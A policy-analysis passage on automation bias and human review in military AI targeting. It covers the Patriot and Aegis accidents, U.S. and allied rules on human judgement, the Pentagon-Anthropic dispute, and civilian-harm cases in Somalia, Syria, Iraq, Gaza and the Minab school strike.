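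The official report doesn't support the claim, made in both Kahn and colleagues' West Point paper and the CSET study, that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe pointed out that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The data showed the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian code, which military aircraft could also send, and the crew had to interpret this information.

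The accident is still a case of people acting against correct machine data, the opposite of what happened to the Tornado. But the people who mattered most listened to their colleagues instead of looking at the display, and there is little sign that anyone read the correct altitude and disbelieved it, so it isn't a simple case of algorithm aversion.

A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had less advanced equipment, but its captain correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner. It was climbing and gave off none of the signals expected from an F-14. According to Cox, the captain didn't report his judgement to Rogers because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture.

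### Doctrine or design?

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use the two systems to argue that organisations can build in a bias towards machines or towards people. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Training relied on rote drills, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. The Navy, by contrast, had several sailors help identify each contact even when Aegis could do it automatically, and warned them that IFF equipment might fail. The three researchers conclude that either approach can lead to disaster.

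The evidence for the Army's bias is good, because the British and American inquiries independently found that crews had learned to trust the system. The evidence for the Navy's bias is weaker. The training manual the study quotes dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned. Under the manual, sailors who are short of time and can't get the correct IFF reply "must assume that the contact is an enemy". This rule reflects scepticism about the equipment, but it hardly encourages caution about firing.

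The comparison also relies on a few accidents 15 years apart. The Vincennes was in a gun battle, unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, so the services' attitudes to automation can't explain all the differences.

Ding puts more of the blame on how the military buys software. Contractors developed both systems under a waterfall model, fixing the requirements early and having operators try the product near the end, when major changes are expensive. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis and had served on ships with earlier systems, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, so crews had to work it out by comparing altitude readings, sometimes in combat. He recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

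Crowe's comments on the official investigation support Ding on this point. He recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen and make crucial information easier to pick out. Ding also challenges Patriot's good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In that war, a timing error in the software stopped a battery from intercepting a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

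Poor design doesn't fully explain these accidents. The British inquiry thought a delay would probably have saved the Tornado even with the same software. The captain of the Sides also reached the right conclusion without Aegis, although the airliner wasn't heading for his ship. Ding studied three accidents and one successful operation but didn't compare them with similarly built systems that had no accidents, so the cases show how bad design can contribute to an accident but not how often it does.

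The two explanations are compatible. The way the Army bought and developed Patriot left a known flaw in the software, and its doctrine called for crews to act quickly on the output. Either better software or more cautious rules might have saved the Tornado. A force that already has a flawed tool can usually change its rules sooner than its software, but Ding is right that what a crew can do is limited. With unreliable IFF and a minute to decide, even experienced operators would have had little evidence for overruling the computer.

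### What a force can change

Automatic engagement is a sensible default against ballistic missiles, because waiting for a person may mean being hit, but much less so when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The default label matters too. The Vincennes crew marked the airliner "assumed enemy" before anyone mentioned an F-14, and Crowe thought Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as hostile even without the F-14 label. An image detector could label a doubtful vehicle "unidentified" instead of "possible launcher", so that the analyst doesn't start from the more dangerous assumption.

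The British inquiry thought that Patriot's criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Somebody in the theatre therefore needed the authority to have them tightened. Letting local commanders make a system more cautious is safer than letting them make it less cautious, because loosening a rule may expose people outside their unit to danger.

Changes to the human part of the workflow also need review. Before the Vincennes reached the Gulf, its captain, Rogers, had moved the ship's best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, where the officer also had to handle radio reports. A less experienced officer took over coordinating air defence. Crist considered the change tactically sound but thought, with hindsight, that it had removed a double check on the information reaching Rogers.

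Crews need to practise on cases where the system or a colleague is wrong. According to Ding, a US government audit found that Aegis crews in tests could predict the next threat's type and roughly where and when it would appear. Such tests are poor preparation for an unexpected airliner. After the shootdown, the official report suggested flying some target drones with civilian codes along airliner routes, close to simulated attackers.

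Rogers had permission to engage at 20 miles but waited, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The delay could have saved the airliner, but nobody used it to check the altitude, and the reports Rogers received became less accurate. Authority to hold fire is therefore more useful if someone has to check a specific fact during the delay. Crowe recommended that a senior air-defence officer confirm important reports, such as a falling altitude, especially when they arrive just before the captain fires. A nearby unit that disagrees, as the Sides did, should also have to say so.

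A force should change its procedures when tests or exercises reveal a problem, without waiting for someone to be killed. After an accident, it should also look for problems other than the one that caused it. Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles might have saved the Tornado, but would not have prevented the ghost tracks in the F/A-18 case.

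## What official rules require of the human

A British minister told Parliament that the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had followed its self-defence rules. A crew can therefore obey its rules and still kill the wrong people, so it matters what the rules require of the person who approves a machine's output. For example, an image analyst whose detector reports a rocket launcher beside a barn might look at the label and confidence score for four seconds, then nominate the target. American policy, allied policy and the law of war could all apply to that approval, but they require quite different things of the analyst.

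### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in November 2012 to reduce failures that "could lead to unintended engagements" (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists at the time). The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

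The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the right level of human judgement can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions of a single weapon. Human judgement also doesn't require manual control. A commander who decides that an autonomous weapon can lawfully search a particular area, and then launches it, has exercised judgement even though nobody approves each target.

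Other parts are more specific. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after changes. The services must train operators in what the system can and can't do, and certify that they have done so. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for urgent military need, but the department must now notify Congress of any waiver.

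One exception to the senior review covers human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects and not people. Patriot and Aegis would probably qualify when they defend against missiles, but they would still need testing and training.

The department doesn't expect weapons to be error-free. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but gives no number for an acceptable level.

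### Why a targeting tool mostly falls outside it

The directive doesn't apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven suggests targets and passes orders to units that have their own weapons, but it doesn't fire any itself, so on the usual reading the directive doesn't cover it.

Whether the directive covers a detector depends on where engineers install it. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that identifies potential targets and points them out to an operator, so it covers an attack drone with a built-in launcher detector. It does not cover the same detector installed in Maven, although an analyst's mistake could kill the same lorry driver. Even the drone would not need the senior review, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt.

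Where the directive does apply, it would hardly affect the analyst's four-second check. Most of its duties fall on designers, testers and trainers before anyone uses the weapon. A screen that lets the operator zoom in and compare sensors helps to meet the design requirement even if the operator never uses those features. Operators must act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, but the directive doesn't specify how much checking that requires.

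The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, which is to select and engage targets without further human intervention, but people still apply the term mainly to drones and munitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that the term should also cover the software that directs those weapons, since the decision to strike increasingly happens there.

That would close only part of the gap, because their proposed definition still covers only software that acts without further human intervention. It leaves out a tool that waits for an analyst's approval, although they also write that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include such a tool. If the Pentagon adopted the narrower version, a vendor could avoid the rules by adding an "approve" button, even if the people pressing it had only four seconds per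 target.

Other Pentagon policy does cover decision-support systems. Ethical principles the department adopted in 2020 require personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with AI, and each tool must have well-defined uses and be tested within them. If the detector's defined use is open desert, an analyst who accepts its label in forest goes against the principles, however long they look at the image. But in a congressional watchdog's report, officials said that AI projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects surveyed included target-recognition systems.

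The US military has also recently revised its targeting doctrine. According to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying Western press reports, the new text states that humans initiate actions under current rules and describes an expected move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. This account is second-hand and comes from an interested party, but if it is accurate, the analyst's four-second approval satisfies the current rule because a person started the action. The future arrangement could put that person on the loop instead of in it.

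### "Meaningful human control" and allied wording

Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. A commander can exercise judgement once, before launch, but "control" suggests that a person can still influence each attack. States have never agreed on how to define the phrase. Article 36 later listed elements of such control, including predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, and enough time to judge and intervene.

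By that standard, the analyst's approval would probably fail. A label and a score give little information about what is beside the barn, and four seconds leave no time to act on a doubt. But a force could reply that its control lies in the whole workflow, including the commander's later decision. Without an agreed threshold, it would be hard to prove the force wrong, even if the commander sees only the analyst's record.

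The United States has objected to requiring human control, arguing in a March 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service that automated identification and engagement can let weapons hit military targets more accurately, with less risk to civilians. A strict requirement for manual control could rule out a function that protects people. This is a fair objection to making a person steer every missile, but it's weaker for target nomination, where a person can check the evidence without taking over the weapon.

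Britain's wording is closer to the American version. Its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. Like Directive 3000.09, this requirement applies to weapons, so it wouldn't specify what an analyst must do with a separate targeting tool. JSP 936, the British directive on AI, is broader and covers such tools.

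NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. They apply to AI in general, so the analyst would have to take care whether or not the detector is part of a weapon. But an officer investigating the four-second approval would still have to decide what level was appropriate, because the principles provide no test for it.

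### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The United States hasn't joined the treaty, but the Pentagon's law-of-war manual also calls for feasible precautions to verify targets. The duty applies whether a person, a weapon or a decision-support system suggested the target.

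"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. If rockets are landing on the base and the launcher is about to fire again, anyone checking the target may have only four seconds. But opening a radar image is feasible if the supposed launcher has been parked for three hours and the image is available on the same map. Approving the target without looking at that image would be hard to defend unless someone else checked the target before the strike.

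Better software can therefore increase what the law requires. For example, an analyst who can open a second source on Maven's shared map can no longer say that the source was unavailable.

Several people can share the work of verification, so the analyst's quick approval isn't necessarily unlawful. A later reviewer may compare the launcher with intercepted radio traffic or check that an old database entry is still correct, which was an issue in the strike on the school in Minab. These checks can be missed if each reviewer assumes that another has done them. The law sets a standard for the attack but doesn't assign the checks to particular people, so a commander has to assign them.

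The word "feasible" is harder to apply to staffing. Suppose a command gives six analysts 5,000 reports a day, leaving 26 seconds for each. "Feasible" could mean only the checking that fits in 26 seconds, or it could include the checking that would have been possible if the command had accepted fewer reports, employed more analysts or held some targets back. The second reading seems better where there is no urgent threat, because otherwise a force could reduce its legal duty by buying a faster tool.

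### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states had endorsed it by 27 November 2024. The declaration isn't legally binding. It applies to military AI in general, including decision support.

Under its training clause, states should train people who use military AI or approve its use. The training should teach them enough about a system's capabilities and limits to make informed judgements and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Few other official texts name this bias, which is the problem that the four-second approval raises. The analyst should at least know that the detector is unreliable in forest. The clause leaves the content of the training to each state, so a short course that makes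 analysts overconfident could count as compliance.

States have also discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A formal group of experts took over in 2017 and has considered political declarations and binding rules. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a ban, which the United States doesn't support. The forum works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement.

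The group's working drafts have called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and have included measures to reduce automation bias among operators. The phrase combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control", which may help states agree but leaves the difference between the terms unresolved. The talks are about autonomous weapons, so even if states adopted the measures on automation bias, they wouldn't clearly cover the same bias in an analyst using a decision-support system, where a person formally makes every decision.

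### The American rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update, and required yearly reviews after that. The update must support AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum also ordered a new training curriculum and common testing methods, and withdrew the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security.

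NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. The memorandum doesn't state when a person must approve a strike or what they must check. An analyst who can reject a nomination has some ability to correct the system, even if four seconds isn't enough time to use it.

The update was still pending on 24 July, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). There was no public sign of a new version by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. The Pentagon could have issued an update without announcing it, but it must notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days.

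In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put clauses on human judgement into its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would turn much of the directive into law and try to define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Systems would have to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon and require the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses.

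The records and the near-miss reports would probably help most with the analyst's case. From the records, an investigator could find out how long the analyst looked and what was on the screen. From the reports, other units could learn about the mistaken label before it caused a death. Realistic testing would be the job of the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

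The committee took most of this language from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill sets two "levels of human judgment" for weapons, defined by risk. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no danger to life if it fails, and a Level 2 weapon poses a moderate to high danger. The definitions don't state how much judgment a person must exercise at either level.

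The bill also requires reviews of "artificial intelligence capabilities", and its design review would consider whether analysts, as well as commanders and operators, can exercise judgement. That seems to cover systems such as Maven. But the bill exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that aren't weapons, which could exclude them. An AI capability counts as Level 2 if it uses certain private data or if its failure would severely affect the mission. A targeting tool that mislabels a few lorries might not meet that test, even if the mistakes killed the drivers.

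On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text of the defence bill. Its announcement didn't mention the human-judgement clauses, so it doesn't show whether they are still in the bill. The House released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not resolved all their differences. The clauses will become law only if both chambers pass them and the president signs the bill.

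The Pentagon is reorganising the people who will apply the rules. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department intends to send its choice of commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. Formally establishing the command requires legislation, but the memo's two signatories wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress didn't act.

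The Senate committee's draft included a similar command, responsible for training and doctrine. That responsibility could matter more to operators than the command's place in the hierarchy, because a single command could write one procedure for checking targets and teach it to every service. The mission statement that Vincent quotes covers building cheap uncrewed systems quickly but does not cover how people should supervise them.

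The Pentagon's AI office has also changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office, using the administration's new term for AI. In a release reposted by Soldier Systems (2026), the department said that existing programmes would continue uninterrupted. The office still supports Maven, and nothing in the release suggests that the new name changes how people review targets.

### The dispute with Anthropic

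A supplier can also try to set limits by contract. The Pentagon asked AI companies to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts that Anthropic refused to let its Claude models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to run them.

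The Trump administration holds that suppliers shouldn't be able to restrict lawful military uses of their technology. On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. NSPM-11, issued later, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. It also requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

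Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts on 9 March. One court issued a preliminary injunction in its favour on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court denied the company's request for a stay, which the Congressional Research Service describes as undoing the injunction. The litigation was reported to be continuing in June (Freedberg, 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*). By September the Pentagon had moved Maven's work to other companies' models.

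Both sides have reasonable concerns: commanders can't plan around a tool that its maker might switch off, and a maker may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable. But neither side's position would change the analyst's four-second review. The Pentagon isn't publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, and Anthropic's limit on such weapons didn't prevent Claude from helping Maven's users identify points of interest. A tool would have stayed within that limit as long as a person approved its output, however briefly they looked.

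### Which rules describe a workflow

A rule describes a workflow if an analyst could use it to decide what to do next. Most of these texts state only a principle, so someone else has to work out the steps.

| Rule | Who has to act | What the analyst must check | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Mostly designers, testers, trainers and senior reviewers, for weapons only | Not specified | None |
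| NATO's AI principles | Anyone who develops or uses AI | Not specified | None |
| Duty to verify | Anyone who plans or decides on an attack | Everything feasible | None |
| Political Declaration | States, through training | Not specified | None |
| NATO's targeting doctrine | Named staff at each step | The object's function and location | None |

Directive 3000.09 sets out a workflow for approving a new weapon, with named officials and conditions they must verify, but not one for approving a target. NATO's targeting doctrine comes closest to a target-approval workflow, because it assigns identification, vetting, validation and the final decision to particular people. It doesn't, however, cover what an analyst should do when a detector with a poor record in forest reports a launcher there. The draft procedures on the Australian Army's site are more practical on this point, but they are suggestions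 rather than official rules.

There are good reasons not to put every step into a directive or treaty. A fixed minimum review time, for example, would often be wrong. About a second per candidate was enough for the novices who looked for Chinese missile sites, but it would be reckless when judging a vehicle under trees.

High-level rules could instead require each unit to have a written procedure based on its tool's measured errors. The procedure would specify when a report needs a second source, who must find it, and what happens if nobody has time to check. It would also set the minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch when some are planted to test them. If analysts who take four seconds per report catch 95% of the planted errors, the unit may have little reason to slow them down, but if they catch only 40%, their commander would have evidence, before a strike goes wrong, that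 the approvals aren't working.

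## What the record of strikes in war shows

Armed forces don't publish how many planted errors their reviewers catch, so outsiders have to judge whether human review works in war from casualty counts, leaks and investigations of individual strikes. Review has clearly failed if the software made a mistake, a person reviewed its output and let the mistake through, and civilians were killed or hurt as a result. Critics have linked AI to civilian deaths in US strikes in Somalia and Syria, Israel's war in Gaza, US strikes in Iraq in 2024 and the 2026 war with Iran, but nobody has publicly shown all three conditions for any named strike in these conflicts. One reason is secrecy. Another is that some of the worst mistakes seem to have started with people or old records, not with the software.

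### Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017, Project Maven's image-recognition models arrived at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that housed US special forces. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Airwars, a London-based group that records civilian casualties, published the analysis jointly with The Intercept in November 2026. These are its counts, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

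| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for about 19.

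That higher rate is weak evidence that targeting got worse. If about 9 of the first 64 strikes and 31 of the next 153 harmed civilians, a gap that large would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed. Reporting may also have improved as journalists and human rights groups paid more attention to the campaign.

The counts are based on local reports, which Airwars grades. In Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a "fair" incident has at least two credible sources and a likely or confirmed military action nearby, and a "confirmed" incident is one for which a force has accepted responsibility. That page put the deaths in fair and confirmed incidents at 91 to 167 for the whole US campaign. Shabibi's figures for four years alone add up to at least 104, so the new comparison probably includes weaker reports or ones that Airwars added later.

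Other things changed at about the same time. President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in March 2017. Before that, US forces had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more contractors. The Intercept (2019) reported Amnesty International's conclusion that the looser rules had allowed mistaken identifications that led to fatal attacks. US Africa Command rejected all of Amnesty's findings.

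The rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so Shabibi's "before" period mixes strict and loose rules. Comparing only the months between March 2017 and Maven's arrival with the two years after it would better separate Maven's effect from that of the rule change, though it would leave few strikes in the "before" period.

It's also unclear how much anyone used the software. Special operators in Somalia disconnected the first version, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. According to Manson's book, the early models' detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain, and at times below 10%. Somalia may not have been new terrain, because engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

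The US military's count is far lower. In early 2020, according to The Intercept (2020), Africa Command acknowledged two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids, a woman and a child killed near El Buur on 1 April 2018. It later accepted a few more deaths. A Pentagon inquiry into the El Buur strike, published by The Intercept (2023), found that the strike had followed standard procedures. The crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado also followed procedure and killed the wrong people. The inquiry can't be used to judge Maven, because there is no public record of whether the software played any part in the strike.

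Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia or made targeting more accurate. But the comparison couldn't have detected a modest improvement, because an increase in deaths from looser rules could have hidden a slight decrease from better detection. The death counts are evidence against the broad promise that AI makes strikes safer, but they can't show at which step the errors arose or whether software caused any of them.

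An updated comparison would be harder to make. According to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026), US Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 3 December, but in 2025 it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm.

### A vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. Most of the American surveillance was directed at the compound. About 300 metres away, friends were driving a 35-year-old farm labourer called Barakat home from work at an olive press.

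Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies the vehicle as the one carrying Barakat. The attack killed his two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off his right arm. Barakat told his story to NPR, the American public broadcaster, within weeks, but Maven's role did not become public until Manson's book in 2026. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

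The software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, so by the usual measures it did well, even if the men were civilians. If they were, the mistake would have come at the next step, when someone had to establish who was inside and whether they threatened the raid. An image detector can't do that, and the commander had little time to do it, since an unknown vehicle near a raid could have been carrying fighters.

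This case does not fit the idea that human review corrects machine error, because the machine detected a real object and people seem to have misjudged it. A more accurate detector would have made no difference, and a worse one might have saved two lives by missing the object. In the raid described earlier, the same ability protected a civilian when Maven quickly found a farmer in a field that US forces were about to hit. Detecting more objects helps civilians only if the people who receive the reports have a way to tell a farm worker from a fighter.

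### The student killed in Iraq

In February 2024 US aircraft struck militia sites in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that Maven's computer vision had helped identify the targets. According to Airwars, this was the first time the US military had publicly linked such software to particular strikes.

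According to local reports, up to three civilians were killed in Iraq. In July 2025 the Defense Department admitted one civilian death. Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student. According to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, his family had received a two-line condolence letter, signed by an Air Force general, that did not explicitly accept responsibility.

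The US military has acknowledged that AI helped find the targets and that the strikes killed a civilian, but the public record does not show whether the AI contributed to the death. The software may have marked the wrong building, and analysts may have accepted it. It may equally have marked a real weapons store, in which case al-Rawi died because the people estimating civilian harm thought nobody was nearby, or because a commander accepted the risk. Moore told Bloomberg that a person checks every step that involves AI, but without the records of this strike, nobody outside the military can tell what that person checked.

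The military could answer most of this with a fairly short disclosure of what the software had reported at that location, whether the report was correct, and how many civilians the staff expected to harm. Those facts would not reveal how the detector works.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The allegations about Gaza concern the human review itself. Israel has publicly described its use of Gospel, a system that proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview that year that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said the new system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war, and that the military attacked half of them.

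Lavender is more controversial because it assesses people. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant, and at its peak marked as many as 37,000 people. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% correct. The military then allowed officers to use the lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

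One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. If that is accurate, the only mistake the review could catch was a woman marked as a target, for example because she had inherited a militant's phone. It would miss a male police officer, a civil defence worker or a man with the same name as a militant, and the officers said that Lavender confused people like these with fighters. Spending longer on the same information wouldn't have helped much, because the reviewer would have needed to examine the intelligence behind the score to catch these mistakes.

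The 10% error rate would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked. The military did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of deaths. The rate depends on how staff defined a militant when they checked the sample, and on the cut-off score they chose. The officers said the cut-off changed, so the error rate may have changed too.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently examine each target to confirm that an attack would be lawful. The dispute is partly about wording, since a database that ranks people by a score could fit both descriptions. Whether analysts examined each target is a factual question. Anonymous officers say that in practice many did not,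 while the military says its rules required it, and both could be true. Logs of review times would settle the question, but Israel has not released any.

Later reporting has put more emphasis on decisions unrelated to software. In December 2024 The New York Times described an order from 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike. In earlier conflicts the limit had rarely reached ten. The military acknowledged that its rules changed after the Hamas attack, but said its forces had acted lawfully. Abraham's sources had also described limits of 15 to 20 civilians for a junior militant.

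A hypothetical calculation shows why that limit matters so much. Suppose a force makes 100 strikes on suspected junior militants and 10 of them are aimed at the wrong man. With a limit of 20 bystanders per strike, the rules would permit up to 2,000 bystander deaths, in addition to the deaths of the 10 misidentified men. Perfect review would cancel the 10 mistaken strikes and save up to 210 people. The other 1,800 possible deaths would come from strikes on correctly identified targets. Many strikes would kill fewer bystanders than the rules allow, so these figures are maximums, but the share of deaths that review could prevent would be about the same for any limit of this size.

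If the allegations are right, errors in Gaza arose at two points. Commanders first set a level of acceptable civilian harm that no amount of checking would have reduced, and analysts then approved names without a check that could have exposed mistakes. Arguments about Lavender's accuracy address only the second error, which would account for the smaller part of the harm.

### The school in Minab

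US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They had used Maven to plan the campaign, and the military said it had hit 6,000 targets in the first two weeks, according to doc.surf.

On the first morning, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had begun calling parents to collect their children after hearing that bombs were falling on Tehran. Airwars (2026) identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The Minab prosecutor counted 156 dead, including an unborn child. Iranian state media had earlier reported 168, a number that many accounts still use.

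The evidence points strongly to the United States as the country that struck the school. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile. A weapons analyst quoted in Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* also identified it as a Tomahawk, though he didn't rule out a previously unknown missile. A map the Pentagon showed reporters on 4 March marked a US strike where the school's city lies. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in May that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." By July the Pentagon had not published its investigation.

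The school building once belonged to the base. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. Within days of the strike, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) suggested that a precision attack on the base had included the school because of outdated information.

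Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what went wrong. An American official told AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike. The finding didn't reach enough of the other staffs and agencies, and the people who developed the target didn't know about it. This matches the report mentioned earlier that an analyst had recorded the change in a tool with no link to the official target database.

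The no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected places should have been a second safeguard. Wes Bryant, who led civilian harm assessments at a Pentagon office set up to protect civilians, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office, and that stopped its work on updating the list. Bryant lost a programme he had worked on, so he isn't a neutral witness, but his account fits the official's.

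The error therefore arose during target development, long before anyone approved a strike. It passed through several later checks because they all relied on the same record. A lawyer, a damage analyst and a commander could each have carefully reviewed the entry "building on a Revolutionary Guard base" and found nothing wrong. They needed a source from outside the database, and one was easy to find because the school had its own website and had been online for years.

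No public investigation has settled whether AI was at fault. Maven may have taken the building from the old database and ranked it, passing on a human error, or it may have had nothing to do with this target. Nobody has produced evidence that software misidentified the school as a military building from imagery. Semafor's conclusion that humans were to blame best fits what is known, though it depends on sources inside an organization that has good reasons to protect a tool it has just adopted.

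Speed could still have contributed. If software lets planners fill a list of 1,000 targets in hours, nobody has to open each file for long enough to notice that it is ten years old. But haste on the day is a poor excuse, because staff had years to correct this record and could have checked it again before the first missile was fired. A ten-minute search for each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which 28 analysts could finish in a day if each spent six hours checking carefully. A military that spends weeks planning a war can find that many people.

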